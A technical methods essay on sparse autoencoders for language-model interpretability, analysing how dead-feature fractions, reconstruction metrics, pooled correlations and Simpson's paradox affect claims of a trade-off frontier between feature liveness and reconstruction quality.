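The results at the two thresholds are consistent because R0 has more features that hardly ever fire but fewer that are only somewhat underused. Baker and Li call this a change in the shape of the usage distribution. The two changes probably differ a lot in size. The reference has almost no features below the tight threshold, so a small increase could produce the +2.8. It has 18.4% below the loose threshold, while R0 has between 5% and 10% if its seeds vary roughly as much as those of the other arms. The advantage in FVE is only about 0.006.

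The next arm, R1, differs from R0 only in the decoder's initial scale, and comparing the two produces the same disagreement between thresholds. Baker and Li require both thresholds to agree, so neither comparison supports a conclusion about liveness. Their correlation across nine arms meets this requirement because it is positive at both thresholds.

### Is uneven use a fault?

Even a perfect dictionary would use some features more than others, because some concepts are more common. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, which imitates this, the true features fire on between 0.05% and 40% of samples, with an average of about 0.21%. The rarest true features would therefore be near-dead at the loose threshold but not at the tight one.

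Steeper distributions give a similar result. The synthetic tests in *Beyond SAEs* make the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Suppose there are 3,072 true features, of which 60 are active on an average sample, and none can fire more than once per sample. A dictionary that recovered all of them perfectly would then have these near-dead fractions:

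| $\beta$ | Below 0.1 of the uniform rate | Below 0.5 of the uniform rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 45% |
| 1 | 0% | 71% |

So a large near-dead fraction at the loose threshold isn't a fault in itself, but a large one at the tight threshold is harder to justify. Even with $\beta = 1$ and Baker and Li's values of $k$ and $d$, no true feature would fall below a tenth of the uniform rate, while 75.4% of the features in their plain Top-K SAE do. Concept frequency would have to fall off much more steeply than this to explain that figure. It might, since nobody knows the true distribution for GELU-1L, but the tight threshold is better for finding wasted capacity.

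### Measures of the whole distribution

Two other measures avoid thresholds by using every feature's firing rate. If $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(d)}$ are the rates in increasing order and $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of all firings, the Gini coefficient and the normalised entropy are

$$G = \frac{2 \sum_i i\, r_{(i)}}{d \sum_i r_{(i)}} - \frac{d+1}{d}, \qquad H = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log d}$$

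Perfectly even use gives $G = 0$ and $H = 1$. The quantity $d^H$ is the number of equally used features that would have the same entropy. In Chaudhry and colleagues' comparison on Pythia-70M at an L0 near 128, $H$ was 0.755 for Top-K and 0.899 for the AEN-SAE. With $d = 4{,}096$ features, these values correspond to about 530 and 1,770 equally used features. The two SAEs had much closer numbers of live features, about 3,600 and 3,970, so the dead fraction reflects little of the difference in how evenly they used their features.

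The part of the Gini coefficient that comes from dead features is easy to remove. If a fraction $\delta$ is dead and $G_{\text{live}}$ is the coefficient for the live features alone, then

$$G = \delta + (1 - \delta)\, G_{\text{live}}$$

Removing the dead features lowers $G$ only from 0.903 to 0.89 for the same Top-K SAE and from 0.670 to 0.66 for the same AEN-SAE. Almost all of the difference in $G$ between them therefore comes from how often their live features fire.

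Comparing the whole distributions of two SAEs doesn't by itself determine which is more even. In this invented example, each SAE has ten features, and their rates are given as multiples of the uniform rate.

| | SAE A | SAE B |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rates | two features at 0.4, eight at 1.15 | one feature at 0.01, nine at 1.11 |
| Near-dead, tight threshold | 0% | 10% |
| Near-dead, loose threshold | 20% | 10% |
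| Gini coefficient | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.976 | 0.957 |

A is better by the tight threshold and the entropy, and B is better by the loose threshold and the Gini coefficient. The entropy is more sensitive than the Gini coefficient to a feature that has almost stopped firing. The Gini coefficient is also hard to compare between SAEs with different settings. No feature can fire more than once per token, so in a Top-K SAE where exactly $k$ features fire on every token, $G$ can't exceed $1 - k/d$. This limit is 0.875 for Baker and Li's settings and 0.969 for Chaudhry and colleagues'.

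### Duplicates

None of these measures detects when two live features point in the same direction. *Beyond SAEs* therefore reports the usable atom fraction, which is the share of features that are neither dead nor duplicates. Its method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. It also includes refitting, which recalculates the sizes of the chosen activations without the L1 penalty, and a similarity penalty, which pushes apart features that fire together. The table shows results for each combination on Pythia-160M, with 12,288 features and an L0 between 108 and 133.

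| Variant | Dead | Duplicates | Usable fraction | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 9,767 | 2,144 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Similarity penalty only | 8,652 | 239 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Refitting only | 0 | 3,191 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The last two variants have equally few dead features, but a quarter of the dictionary is redundant in one of them. On the image model CLIP, none of the four variants had any dead features, although the usable fraction ranged from 0.25 to 1.00. Removing the duplicates on Pythia didn't lower $R^2$, so these results don't suggest that a fully used dictionary has to reconstruct worse.

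This measure also needs a cut-off for how similar two directions must be before one counts as a duplicate. Similar directions can have different meanings. In the same paper, a feature for golden retrievers in a small dictionary corresponds to six in a larger one, for things like fur, tails and puppies. Each of the six has a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.75 with the original and about 0.5 with the others. A loose enough cut-off would count these six as duplicates, and even a feature that counts as usable may not be correct.

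### Error hidden by one direction

A different problem with FVE is that it gives more weight to directions with more variance. In the middle layers of the ten language models Delisle and Tan tested, 70% to 99.9% of the variance was along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the activations vary most. The cause is massive activations, which are huge values in a few dimensions on certain tokens, often the first. Subtracting the mean doesn't remove PC1 because these values vary across tokens.

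If PC1 has a share $w_1$ of the variance, the unexplained variance splits into two parts:

$$1 - \text{FVE} = w_1 (1 - \text{FVE}_{\text{PC1}}) + (1 - w_1)(1 - \text{FVE}_{\text{rest}})$$

The SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained reproduced PC1 almost perfectly, so the first part nearly vanishes and

$$1 - \text{FVE}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{1 - \text{FVE}}{1 - w_1}$$

When PC1 accounts for 90% of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is ten times the reported error. An SAE with an FVE of 0.98 therefore leaves 20% of the remaining variance unexplained, and one with 0.97 leaves 30%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 is even more dominant, Delisle and Tan's SAEs had an FVE of 0.9996 but missed 33.0% of the variance outside PC1.

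The choice of reconstruction metric can reverse a comparison. When Delisle and Tan whitened the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B before training, the error outside PC1 fell by 39.4%, but the total error rose to 2.4 times what it had been. In Simon and colleagues' experiments on other networks, whitening also removed the features that were dead at the start. If it does the same on Qwen, there would be a trade-off between dead features and reconstruction as measured by total FVE, but both would improve if reconstruction were measured by FVE outside PC1.

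Delisle and Tan's remedy is to remove PC1 before training and add it back to the reconstruction. This lowered the error outside PC1 by 33.9% on Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% on the other models they tested. It probably helps because, on a token with massive activations, a standard SAE fills about 63 of its 64 places with features partly aligned with PC1.

The problem is much smaller when researchers rescale every token's activation vector to the same length. For one SAE trained on GPT-2, using the original activations, the error outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total error, but with normalised activations it was only 1.03 times the total. Chaudhry and colleagues rescale this way, so PC1 probably doesn't explain their results. Baker and Li divide all activations by a single constant, which leaves PC1's share unchanged, and they don't report that share. Massive activations come from the early layers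 of deeper networks, so Baker and Li's one-layer model may not have any.

The fraction of loss recovered depends on the baseline. Chaudhry and colleagues replace activations with the batch average instead of zeros, because zeros can disrupt a language model in ways that have little to do with the missing information. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.3 with the SAE, 10 with zeros and 6 with the average. The SAE then recovers 96% of the loss with zeros as the baseline and 90% with the average.

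### What to report

A study that compares liveness with reconstruction should report:

1. how many tokens it used to measure liveness, and how often each feature fired on them;
2. $k$ (or L0) and the number of features, which together give the uniform rate;
3. the number of duplicates, and the cosine similarity above which two features count as duplicates;
4. FVE in total and outside PC1, PC1's share of the variance, and any rescaling of the activations;
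5. the baseline for the fraction of loss recovered.

The firing counts, one per feature, matter most because readers can use them to calculate the dead fraction, the near-dead fraction at any threshold, the Gini coefficient and the entropy.

The sample also has to be large enough for the dictionary. A feature that fires at a tenth of the uniform rate should fire about ten times in

$$N = 100\, \frac{d}{k}$$

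tokens, and its chance of staying silent is then about 0.005% if tokens are independent. Baker and Li's SAE needs only 800 tokens by this rule. A dictionary of 131,072 features with $k = 32$ needs about 410,000, and one of 16 million needs 50 million, five times Gao and colleagues' window.

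## Why a correlation pooled over models can mislead

Even when studies measure dead features and reconstruction in the same way, a correlation between the two can mislead if it pools SAEs of different designs. SAEs that reconstruct better might have fewer dead features within every model family, but more when the families are pooled. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The correlation across Baker and Li's nine arms could mislead in this way.

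### Two invented families

In this invented example, each of two families contains three SAEs.

| Family | FVE | Near-dead features |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | 22% |
| A | 0.84 | 20% |
| A | 0.85 | 18% |
| B | 0.89 | 78% |
| B | 0.90 | 76% |
| B | 0.91 | 74% |

Within each family, the share of near-dead features is 2 percentage points lower for each additional 0.01 of FVE, so the correlation is −1. The correlation across all six SAEs is +0.95 because every SAE in family B has both a higher FVE and a larger share of near-dead features than any SAE in family A.

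Using the pooled correlation to predict the effect of tuning an SAE in family A would give the wrong direction. The correlation is more useful for choosing between the families, since FVE and the near-dead fraction are both higher in B than in A. But that is a single comparison between two families, however many SAEs each contains, and any other difference between A and B could explain it.

The pooled correlation would still be positive if the families were closer together. If the near-dead fractions in B were 27%, 25% and 23%, it would be +0.66. Rank correlations are less sensitive to the size of the gap. Spearman's correlation for the six SAEs in the table is +0.54, and it would be the same with these smaller fractions.

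### Correlations between groups

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950), the classic warning about group data, used the 1930 US census to compare correlations across individuals with correlations across regions. Among individuals, the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was +0.118. Across nine regions, the correlation between the percentages of foreign-born and illiterate residents was −0.619. Immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than other people, but they were more common in regions where illiteracy was low.

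The size of a group correlation also depends on how the groups are defined. Robinson found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was +0.203 among individuals, +0.773 across the 48 states and +0.946 across the nine regions. He concluded that group correlations can't substitute for individual ones. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea to a 1939 paper by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike and the term "ecological fallacy" to 1958.

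Baker and Li calculated their correlation across arms, as Robinson did across regions, so it doesn't have to hold among the seeds of one arm or among the arms of one family.

### Splitting a correlation into two parts

The covariance of two measures over all SAEs is the sum of a part between families and a part within them. Dividing by the two overall standard deviations gives a rearranged version of Robinson's equation:

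$$r = r_{\text{between}}\,\eta_x\,\eta_y + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-\eta_x^2)(1-\eta_y^2)}$$

- $r$ is the pooled correlation between $x$ and $y$, here FVE and the near-dead fraction, over all SAEs.
- $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the family means, with each family weighted by its number of SAEs.
- $\eta_x^2$ is the share of the variance in $x$ that lies between families, and $\eta_y^2$ is the same share for $y$. Their positive square roots, $\eta_x$ and $\eta_y$, are known as correlation ratios.
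- $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation that remains after subtracting each family's mean from its members' values.

In the invented example, 93.1% of the variance in FVE and 99.7% of the variance in the near-dead fraction lie between the families. With two families, $r_{\text{between}}$ can only be +1 or −1, and here it is +1. The equation gives

$$r = 0.963 - 0.015 = 0.948$$

so the perfect negative correlation inside the families lowers the pooled figure by only 0.015. If half the variance in each measure lay between the families, the two parts would cancel and $r$ would be zero.

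In Robinson's census data, regions account for little of the variation between individuals, so the strong negative correlation between regions hardly affects the correlation across individuals. SAE designs, by contrast, often differ far more from one another than runs of the same design with different seeds do, so a pooled correlation mostly reflects differences between designs.

Robinson describes $r_{\text{within}}$ as the average of the correlations inside the groups, weighted by group size. Bliese instead uses the correlation after subtracting group means, as in the list above, in *Covariance Theoreom Decomposition of Bivariate Two-Level Correlation*, the documentation for a statistical function that performs this calculation. The two definitions can give very different values when some groups vary more than others, and the equation is guaranteed to hold only for the second.

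Simpson's paradox has also appeared in machine learning. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, studied about 150 image classifiers from a contest to predict how well trained networks handle new data. One of their measures, Alpha, describes how the eigenvalues of a network's weight matrices are distributed. In one of the contest's two tasks, Alpha fell as test accuracy rose among networks of the same depth, but rose with accuracy when they pooled networks of different depths. A measure based on the largest eigenvalue showed the opposite pattern. Neither trend reversed in the other task, so pooling was misleading for only one of the two collections of networks. Some of the trends among networks of the same depth were weak. *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) found a similar reversal in language models when the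 collection included models trained with unusually large learning rates.

### A reversal in Baker and Li's noise experiments

Baker and Li report a reversal in their own data, although it concerns the stability of feature selection rather than liveness. When a variational SAE learns its variance, noise in its scores can make two passes over the same token select different features. Baker and Li measure stability as the number of features selected in both passes divided by the number selected in at least one, so a value of 1 means the noise never changes the selection.

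One of the designs they tested was a JumpReLU SAE with a target L0 of 256. They trained it at ten noise settings:

| Initial noise scale | L0 | FVE | Stability | L0 between 240 and 320? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 121.7 | 0.340 | 0.263 | No |
| 0.368 | 202.7 | 0.467 | 0.320 | No |
| 0.223 | 331.4 | 0.635 | 0.553 | No |
| 0.174 | 319.4 | 0.679 | 0.724 | Yes |
| 0.135 | 268.1 | 0.707 | 0.719 | Yes |
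| 0.105 | 269.4 | 0.748 | 0.710 | Yes |
| 0.082 | 269.0 | 0.771 | 0.722 | Yes |
| 0.064 | 269.3 | 0.781 | 0.720 | Yes |
| 0.050 | 270.6 | 0.785 | 0.708 | Yes |
| 0.050 | 270.3 | 0.785 | 0.709 | Yes |

The correlation between FVE and stability is +0.96 over all ten settings, but −0.55 over the seven where L0 is between 240 and 320. The confounder is L0, which has a correlation of +0.75 with FVE across the ten settings. Strong noise lowers L0 because it pushes many scores below their thresholds faster than training can lower the thresholds. An SAE with only 122 active features reconstructs worse than one with 270, whichever features it selects.

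This isn't a complete Simpson's paradox, because the correlation is +0.97 among the three settings outside the band. If the settings inside and outside the band are treated as two groups, the equation gives

$$0.961 = 0.785 + 0.176$$

with an $r_{\text{within}}$ of +0.85. That is strongly positive even though seven of the ten settings belong to the group with the negative correlation. The three settings outside the band vary so much more that they dominate the calculation. Averaging the two groups' correlations by size would give −0.10 instead.

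The −0.55 is also weak evidence of a negative relation. With seven points, p is about 0.2, and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.92 to +0.35. Two of the seven points have the same noise scale because the implementation sets a minimum. Stability varies only from 0.708 to 0.724 in the band, so small random differences could change the correlation a lot.

The correlation within the band also depends on the band's limits. Without the setting at an L0 of 319.4, it shrinks to −0.28. Raising the upper limit from 320 to 335 would include the setting at 331.4 and change the correlation to +0.68. Baker and Li added four of the seven settings after seeing that L0 had moved, and they call the whole experiment exploratory. The data still show that FVE can rise by about 0.11 with almost no change in stability, which is enough to make the pooled +0.96 misleading.

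Baker and Li ran the same kind of experiment on Top-K and BatchTopK SAEs, which fix L0 by design. In both, FVE and stability rose together, with correlations of about +0.95 over six noise settings. Yet at each setting, the design with the higher FVE had the lower stability. Comparing the designs at one noise level would therefore suggest a trade-off that doesn't appear when the noise varies within either design.

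### What the nine-arm correlation can support

Baker and Li report their nine-arm correlations (+0.90 at the tight near-dead threshold and +0.78 at the loose one) without listing the arms, plotting them or giving their values. Their other comparisons involve about ten noise-free arms with at least six seeds, so it isn't clear which nine they included. The plain Top-K SAE may have been left out, since it has no variance to fix.

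The published comparisons are still enough to rank five arms that have the L2 penalty: the reference Top-K SAE and the variational SAEs R0 to R3. R2 adds a matching rule for the decoder's gradient, and R3 also matches the distribution of the initial weights. Baker and Li found no significant difference between R3 and the reference. In the table, rank 1 is the lowest value.

| Arm | FVE | Near-dead, tight threshold | Near-dead, loose threshold |
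|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R2 | 2 | 4 or 5 | 5 |
| Reference | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| R3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| R0 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 1 |

Two ranks are uncertain because Baker and Li report most differences relative to the spread between seeds, which varies from arm to arm. Some of the other ranks reflect differences too small to be significant.

Among these five arms, Spearman's correlation is −0.3 at the loose threshold and either +0.4 or +0.7 at the tight one. None of these correlations can be distinguished from zero with so few arms. The sign also differs between the two thresholds, so by Baker and Li's rule the five arms don't show any relation between reconstruction and liveness.

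The full set of arms probably forms two clusters. FVE in the five arms ranges from 0.828 to about 0.852, while the plain Top-K SAE is at 0.900 and the variational SAE in its public form at 0.889. The gap between 0.852 and 0.889 is wider than the range of the five arms.

The L2 penalty doesn't separate these clusters neatly, because the public variational SAE has the penalty but reconstructs almost as well as plain Top-K. Unlike the five arms, this SAE doesn't subtract a bias from the input before encoding. When Baker and Li changed one implementation detail at a time, this bias had by far the largest effect on the near-dead fraction, with a Cohen's $d$ of 121.7 at the tight threshold and 174.5 at the loose one. They don't report the effect's direction. The clusters could therefore depend on the bias as much as on the penalty.

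If the other four arms are above these five on both measures, and in the same order on both, the correlation across all nine is +0.78 at the loose threshold. At the tight threshold it is +0.90 if R2 has more near-dead features than R0. Both match the published figures, which makes two clusters more plausible but doesn't prove that these were the arms, because other sets of nine could produce the same two correlations.

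Clusters alone can produce a high rank correlation. The table shows Spearman's correlation for nine arms whose families don't overlap on either measure and are in the same order on both.

| Sizes of the families | Arms in opposite order inside every family | No relation inside the families (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | +0.50 | +0.75 |
| 3, 3 and 3 | +0.80 | +0.90 |

With families of four and five and no relation inside either, the correlation would reach +0.78 or more 41% of the time, and +0.90 or more 8% of the time. Baker and Li's p-values are much smaller because they don't account for any such clustering. But two such clusters can't produce +0.90 if the order is completely reversed inside both. A reversal as extreme as the one in the invented example is therefore unlikely here, but there may well be no relation inside the clusters.

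Among the nine configurations on this one network, those that reconstructed better tended to have more near-dead features. That could help someone choose between them, but it doesn't establish that the same pattern holds when tuning any one design, or identify which difference between the designs is responsible.

Publishing the nine pairs of means, with the penalty and bias setting of each arm, would settle most of this. Adding the individual seeds would help less than one might expect from how many there are. When the plain Top-K SAE and the reference arm are pooled, about 99.9% of the variance in FVE lies between the two arms, so the correlation among seeds within each arm could change the pooled correlation by at most about 0.04. Baker and Li would have to calculate the correlation within an arm to learn how its seeds behave, and even that would describe random variation between training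 runs, which may not resemble the effect of changing a setting.

### When holding something fixed creates a correlation

The usual way to guard against confounding is to compare SAEs that are alike in other respects, as Baker and Li did for L0. But if both measures affect the property held fixed, this can create a false correlation, an error known as collider bias.

Suppose that reconstruction and liveness are unrelated in a set of 100 SAEs, with 25 in each combination of good or bad reconstruction and many or few dead features. Researchers release an SAE only if it does well on at least one of the two:

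| | Few dead features | Many dead features |
|---|---|---|
| Good reconstruction | 25 released | 25 released |
| Bad reconstruction | 25 released | 25 discarded |

Of the 75 released SAEs, all those with bad reconstruction have few dead features, but only half of those with good reconstruction do. The correlation between good reconstruction and having few dead features is −0.5. Anyone who studied only the released SAEs would see a trade-off that the selection had created. Selecting only the SAEs on a frontier is a more extreme case, because a frontier slopes by definition. Tests for a shared frontier therefore also need the runs that fell short of it.

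Whether it is safe to hold L0 fixed depends on the SAE's design. In a Top-K SAE, $k$ sets L0, and neither dead features nor reconstruction quality can change $k$. With an L1 penalty or JumpReLU, L0 is partly a result of training. It equals the sum of all the features' firing rates, so an SAE with many dead features can reach a given L0 only if its live features fire more often. If a researcher trains many such SAEs and keeps only those near a target L0, the ones with many dead features may be those with weaker penalties on their activations. A weaker penalty also improves reconstruction, so this selection could make dead features appear to go with better reconstruction.

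In Baker and Li's JumpReLU experiment, the noise changed L0, FVE and stability. Keeping only the settings with an L0 near 270 or 320 also removed the three with the strongest noise, so the correlation of −0.55 applies only to noise scales between 0.05 and 0.17. The noise still varies within that range and affects FVE, so the correlation can't show how reconstruction would change with stability if the noise stayed the same.

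A comparison at equal L0 is still useful for someone who needs a particular level of sparsity, because it describes the SAEs available at that level. But to test whether improving reconstruction reduces the number of live features, researchers need to fix the source network, dictionary size and $k$ before training, vary one other setting within a single family, and include every run, even those that failed.

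## How to test for one frontier across model families

A correlation between dead features and reconstruction quality within one model family would not establish a frontier, even with every other setting fixed. The correlation describes how the trained SAEs vary, whereas a frontier marks the best attainable results, and most trained SAEs fall short of it.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 SAEs on two image generators for *D-Scope*, and six of these SAEs illustrate the difference. All six reconstruct the activations of layer 14 of the generator Nitro-1-PixArt. They have 18,432 features, the same training data and an L0 between 61 and 66. The two SAEs in each family differ mainly in the initial value of the bias $b$, which was either zero or the mean activation. A feature counts as dead here if it didn't fire in the 256,000 training tokens before the chosen checkpoint. EV, the paper's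 measure of explained variance, is closely related to FVE.

| Family | Starting bias | L0 | Dead | EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Zero | 66.2 | 91.3% | 0.935 |
| L1 | Mean | 63.3 | 62.2% | 0.927 |
| JumpReLU | Zero | 62.6 | 96.4% | 0.961 |
| JumpReLU | Mean | 61.4 | 90.6% | 0.968 |
| Top-K | Zero | 64 | 34.5% | 0.972 |
| Top-K | Mean | 64 | 4.5% | 0.973 |

In the L1 family, centering revived features but worsened reconstruction, although the lower L0 may account for part of the loss. The centered Top-K SAE is much better than either L1 SAE on both measures, so the L1 pair is far from the limit for this layer, and the trade-off between them does not mark a frontier. In the other two families, centering improved both measures, so the uncentered SAEs were not on a frontier, though the table does not show that the centered ones are.

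### What a single frontier predicts

Suppose the source network, L0, dictionary size and training data are fixed. If there is a single frontier, no change to the design or training of an SAE that has reached it can both improve reconstruction and reduce the near-dead fraction. Well-tuned families should also reach the same curve, though they could occupy different parts of it. For example, L2-penalised SAEs could have fewer near-dead features, while plain Top-K SAEs reconstruct more accurately. But where two families have the same near-dead fraction, their best FVEs should match.

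One rival claim is that each family has its own frontier. An encoder that scores all features in one pass might have a limit that tuning can't remove, while an encoder that picks features one at a time might have a different limit.

Another possibility is that nothing forces a trade-off in the range anyone has tested. In that case, a single SAE could have both the best FVE and the fewest near-dead features, and every apparent trade-off would come from an imperfect recipe. The earlier argument that reviving a feature need not raise the error under ideal encoding supports this view. The cosine scoring results also support it, since both measures improved on most of the layers tested.

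The single-frontier claim is hard to refute unless it specifies a budget and a margin in advance. Any finite set of SAEs has some undominated members, and if a new SAE beats them, a defender can reply that the true frontier lies further out. A testable version would be, for example, that no family will exceed a given curve by more than 0.005 in FVE after 500 million training tokens and 50 tuning runs.

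### Small details that move an SAE

Baker and Li's stepwise matching illustrates how easily SAEs move towards or away from any frontier. In the table, each arm from R1 to R3 changes one detail of the arm above it to match the reference Top-K SAE with an L2 penalty. The near-dead fractions use the loose threshold.

| Arm | Detail changed | FVE | Near-dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | – | about 0.852 | 5–10% |
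| R1 | Initial scale of the decoder | 0.828 | 18.2% |
| R2 | Projection of the decoder's gradient | about 0.842 | 22.0% |
| R3 | Distribution of the initial weights | 0.846 | about 19% |
| Reference | – | 0.846 | 18.4% |

The values for R0 are estimates from the reported effect sizes. R2's FVE follows from the statement that it closes 78.9% of the gap between R1 and the reference:

$$0.828 + 0.789 \times (0.846 - 0.828) \approx 0.842$$

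At this threshold, changing the decoder's scale lowered FVE and left more features near-dead. The gradient projection then raised FVE but further increased the number of near-dead features, and the new weight distribution improved both measures.

The reference dominates R2, so R2 is not on a frontier. The reference isn't on one either, because R0 beats it on both measures at this threshold, though not at the tight one. R0 is also better than R1 and R2 on both measures. A study that trained only R1 and R2 would have found a trade-off of 1.4 points of FVE for 3.8 points of near-dead features, but this would reflect two imperfect recipes rather than a limit on what training can achieve.

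None of these arms dominates the plain Top-K SAE, which has an FVE of 0.900 and 75.4% of its features near-dead. It and R0 are the natural candidates for a frontier on this network. But the details that separate R0 from R1 don't appear in the loss function, and a paper comparing two families might not mention them. If one default setting can change FVE by more than 0.02 and the share of near-dead features by about ten percentage points, a comparison of two families at their default settings is weak evidence of their limits.

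### A protocol

A test of the single-frontier claim could proceed in this order:

1. Fix the source network, L0, dictionary size, training data and number of training tokens.
2. Tune every family with the same number of runs, and keep the results of all of them.
3. Train each configuration that matters with several seeds.
4. Starting from a good configuration in each family, change one factor at a time.
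5. For each factor, estimate how FVE changes with the near-dead fraction inside the family.
6. Find each family's undominated configurations, and measure how certain their membership is.
7. Compare these sets between families with a permutation test that shuffles the family labels.
8. Draw a common curve from all families but one, and use it to predict the best results of the family left out.
9. Repeat steps 5 to 8 at the tight and the loose near-dead threshold.

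Fixing L0 takes some work for L1 and JumpReLU SAEs because their L0 depends on training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a controller that keeps a running average of L0 and, after each batch, raises or lowers the sparsity penalty by up to 0.03% until the average meets the target. This avoids selecting SAEs by their final L0.

MacMillan and Ouellette found that SAEs with a lower $k$ took much longer to clear their dead features, especially when the dictionary was large. Their sparser SAEs also gained no measurable accuracy from a larger dictionary, possibly because so many of the extra features were still dead. Training on too few tokens could therefore make a model family whose SAEs clear dead features slowly look worse than a faster one, even if both would reach the same results with more training. Recording both measures at several points in training would show whether the dead fraction was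 still falling when the run ended.

Tuning one family more than another creates a similar bias. If the FVEs of a family's tuning runs are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 50 runs will be about 0.011 higher on average than the best of 5. The search ranges also have to suit each family. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had few dead features in their JumpReLU SAEs, but only after adjusting some of the standard hyperparameters for their synthetic data.

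The number of seeds needed depends mostly on liveness. Baker and Li's effect sizes imply that the near-dead fraction at the loose threshold varies by about one percentage point between seeds, ten times as much as FVE. The standard error of a difference between two arms would be about 0.6 points with five seeds per arm and about 0.4 points with 13.

Step 4 has to be done separately in each family because the same change can affect each family differently. In Baker and Li's SAEs with the L2 penalty, the gradient projection changed FVE by 14 times the spread between seeds. In plain Top-K SAEs, it had no detectable effect on any of the four metrics. Changing one factor at a time can miss adjustments that work only in combination, so the tuning runs in step 2 should vary several factors at once.

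For step 5, it is better to report the two changes side by side than to divide one by the other. Between R1 and the reference, FVE differs by 0.018, but the near-dead fraction differs by only 0.2 points, which is well within the noise. Dividing by such a small, noisy difference could give a huge ratio of either sign.

The same small difference matters in step 6. The reference doesn't strictly dominate R1, because R1 has slightly fewer near-dead features. To measure how much this result depends on chance, a researcher could repeatedly resample each arm's seeds with replacement, recalculate the means and find the undominated set again. In about three out of ten resamples, R1 would have more near-dead features than the reference and would be dominated. Reporting the share of resamples in which each arm is undominated is more informative than drawing a single line through the best points.

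A family that cannot have dead features would help to locate the end of the curve where every feature is alive. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes one such design, Feature Choice, in which every feature has to fire in every batch. If a Feature Choice SAE matched the best FVE of the other families at the same L0, there would be no trade-off between reconstruction and avoiding strictly dead features. If its FVE were lower, the difference would be an upper bound on how much FVE must be lost to keep every feature alive, since another design might lose less.

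### Comparing the families' best results

To define each family's best results for steps 7 and 8, let $e_j(u)$ be the smallest unexplained share of variance (1 − FVE) among family $j$'s configurations with a near-dead fraction of at most $u$. As $u$ rises, more configurations qualify, so $e_j(u)$ falls in steps or stays flat. Joining the points with straight lines would assume that SAEs can achieve the results in between, which nobody has established.

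For two families A and B, the test statistic could be the average log ratio

$$T = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{u} \ln \frac{e_A(u)}{e_B(u)}$$

over $m$ values of $u$ that both families reach. A single frontier predicts a $T$ near zero. The permutation test works like Baker and Li's comparison of two arms, but it shuffles family labels and uses $T$ instead of the difference in means.

The test should shuffle family labels across whole configurations rather than individual seeds, because runs that differ only in seed give nearly the same result. This limits what a small study can detect. With three configurations in each of two families, there are only 20 ways to assign the family labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.1. With five in each, there are 252 ways and the minimum is 0.008.

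A small p-value could still mean either that one family's limit is worse or that its good settings are harder to find. Giving the weaker family a larger tuning budget would help to tell these apart. If the gap keeps shrinking as the budget grows, the earlier runs hadn't reached that family's limit.

A large p-value doesn't establish a single frontier either. Baker and Li say of R3 that their comparison with the reference was not a formal test of equivalence. To support the single-frontier claim, the whole confidence interval for $T$ would have to lie within the margin set in advance.

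Predicting the results for a held-out family is the harder test. If there is a single frontier, the family's best configurations will come close to the common curve without passing it. Passing it by more than the margin would show that the curve is not a limit, while falling well short even after extensive tuning would suggest that the family probably has its own frontier. Leaving out each family in turn would also guard against choosing the easiest one to predict.

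### The metafrontier

Production economists face a similar problem when they compare firms that have access to different technologies. Battese, Rao and O'Donnell (2004) developed metafrontier analysis to handle this and applied it to garment makers in five regions of Indonesia. They estimated a frontier for each region, which gives the highest output that a firm there could get from its inputs. They then fitted the metafrontier, the lowest curve that is nowhere below any regional frontier. A firm's shortfall from the metafrontier splits into its distance from its own region's frontier and the distance between the two frontiers. The technology gap ratio is the ratio of the regional frontier to the metafrontier.

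For SAEs, families take the place of regions. The common envelope is $e^*(u)$, the lowest $e_j(u)$ of any family. An SAE in family $j$ with unexplained variance $e$ and near-dead fraction $u$ then satisfies

$$\frac{e^*(u)}{e} = \frac{e_j(u)}{e} \times \frac{e^*(u)}{e_j(u)}$$

The first factor on the right measures how close the SAE is to the best in its family, and the second measures how close that family is to the best of all families. Both factors are at most 1.

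The JumpReLU SAE with a zero starting bias in the opening table can serve as an example, with dead features in place of near-dead ones. It leaves 3.94% of the variance unexplained. The best JumpReLU SAE on that layer at a similar L0 leaves 3.23%, and the best Top-K SAE leaves 2.69%. No SAE in the comparison has a lower error, so

$$\frac{2.69}{3.94} = \frac{3.23}{3.94} \times \frac{2.69}{3.23} = 0.82 \times 0.83 = 0.68$$

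About half of this SAE's shortfall disappears with a better starting bias, and the rest separates the two families.

The three claims make different predictions about these quantities. If there is a single frontier, the second factor approaches 1 for every family as tuning improves. If each family has its own frontier, that factor stays below 1 for at least one family. If no limit binds, $e^*(u)$ is flat, because allowing more dead features doesn't lower the best attainable error. In the opening table, $e^*(u)$ is flat from 4.5% dead features upwards, since the SAE with the fewest dead features also has the highest EV.

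Anyone can switch from L1 to Top-K, so the common envelope is the relevant standard for choosing an SAE. The separate family frontiers are useful for explaining why designs differ. In economics, by contrast, a garment maker may be unable to move to a region with better suppliers, so its regional frontier can be the only relevant standard.

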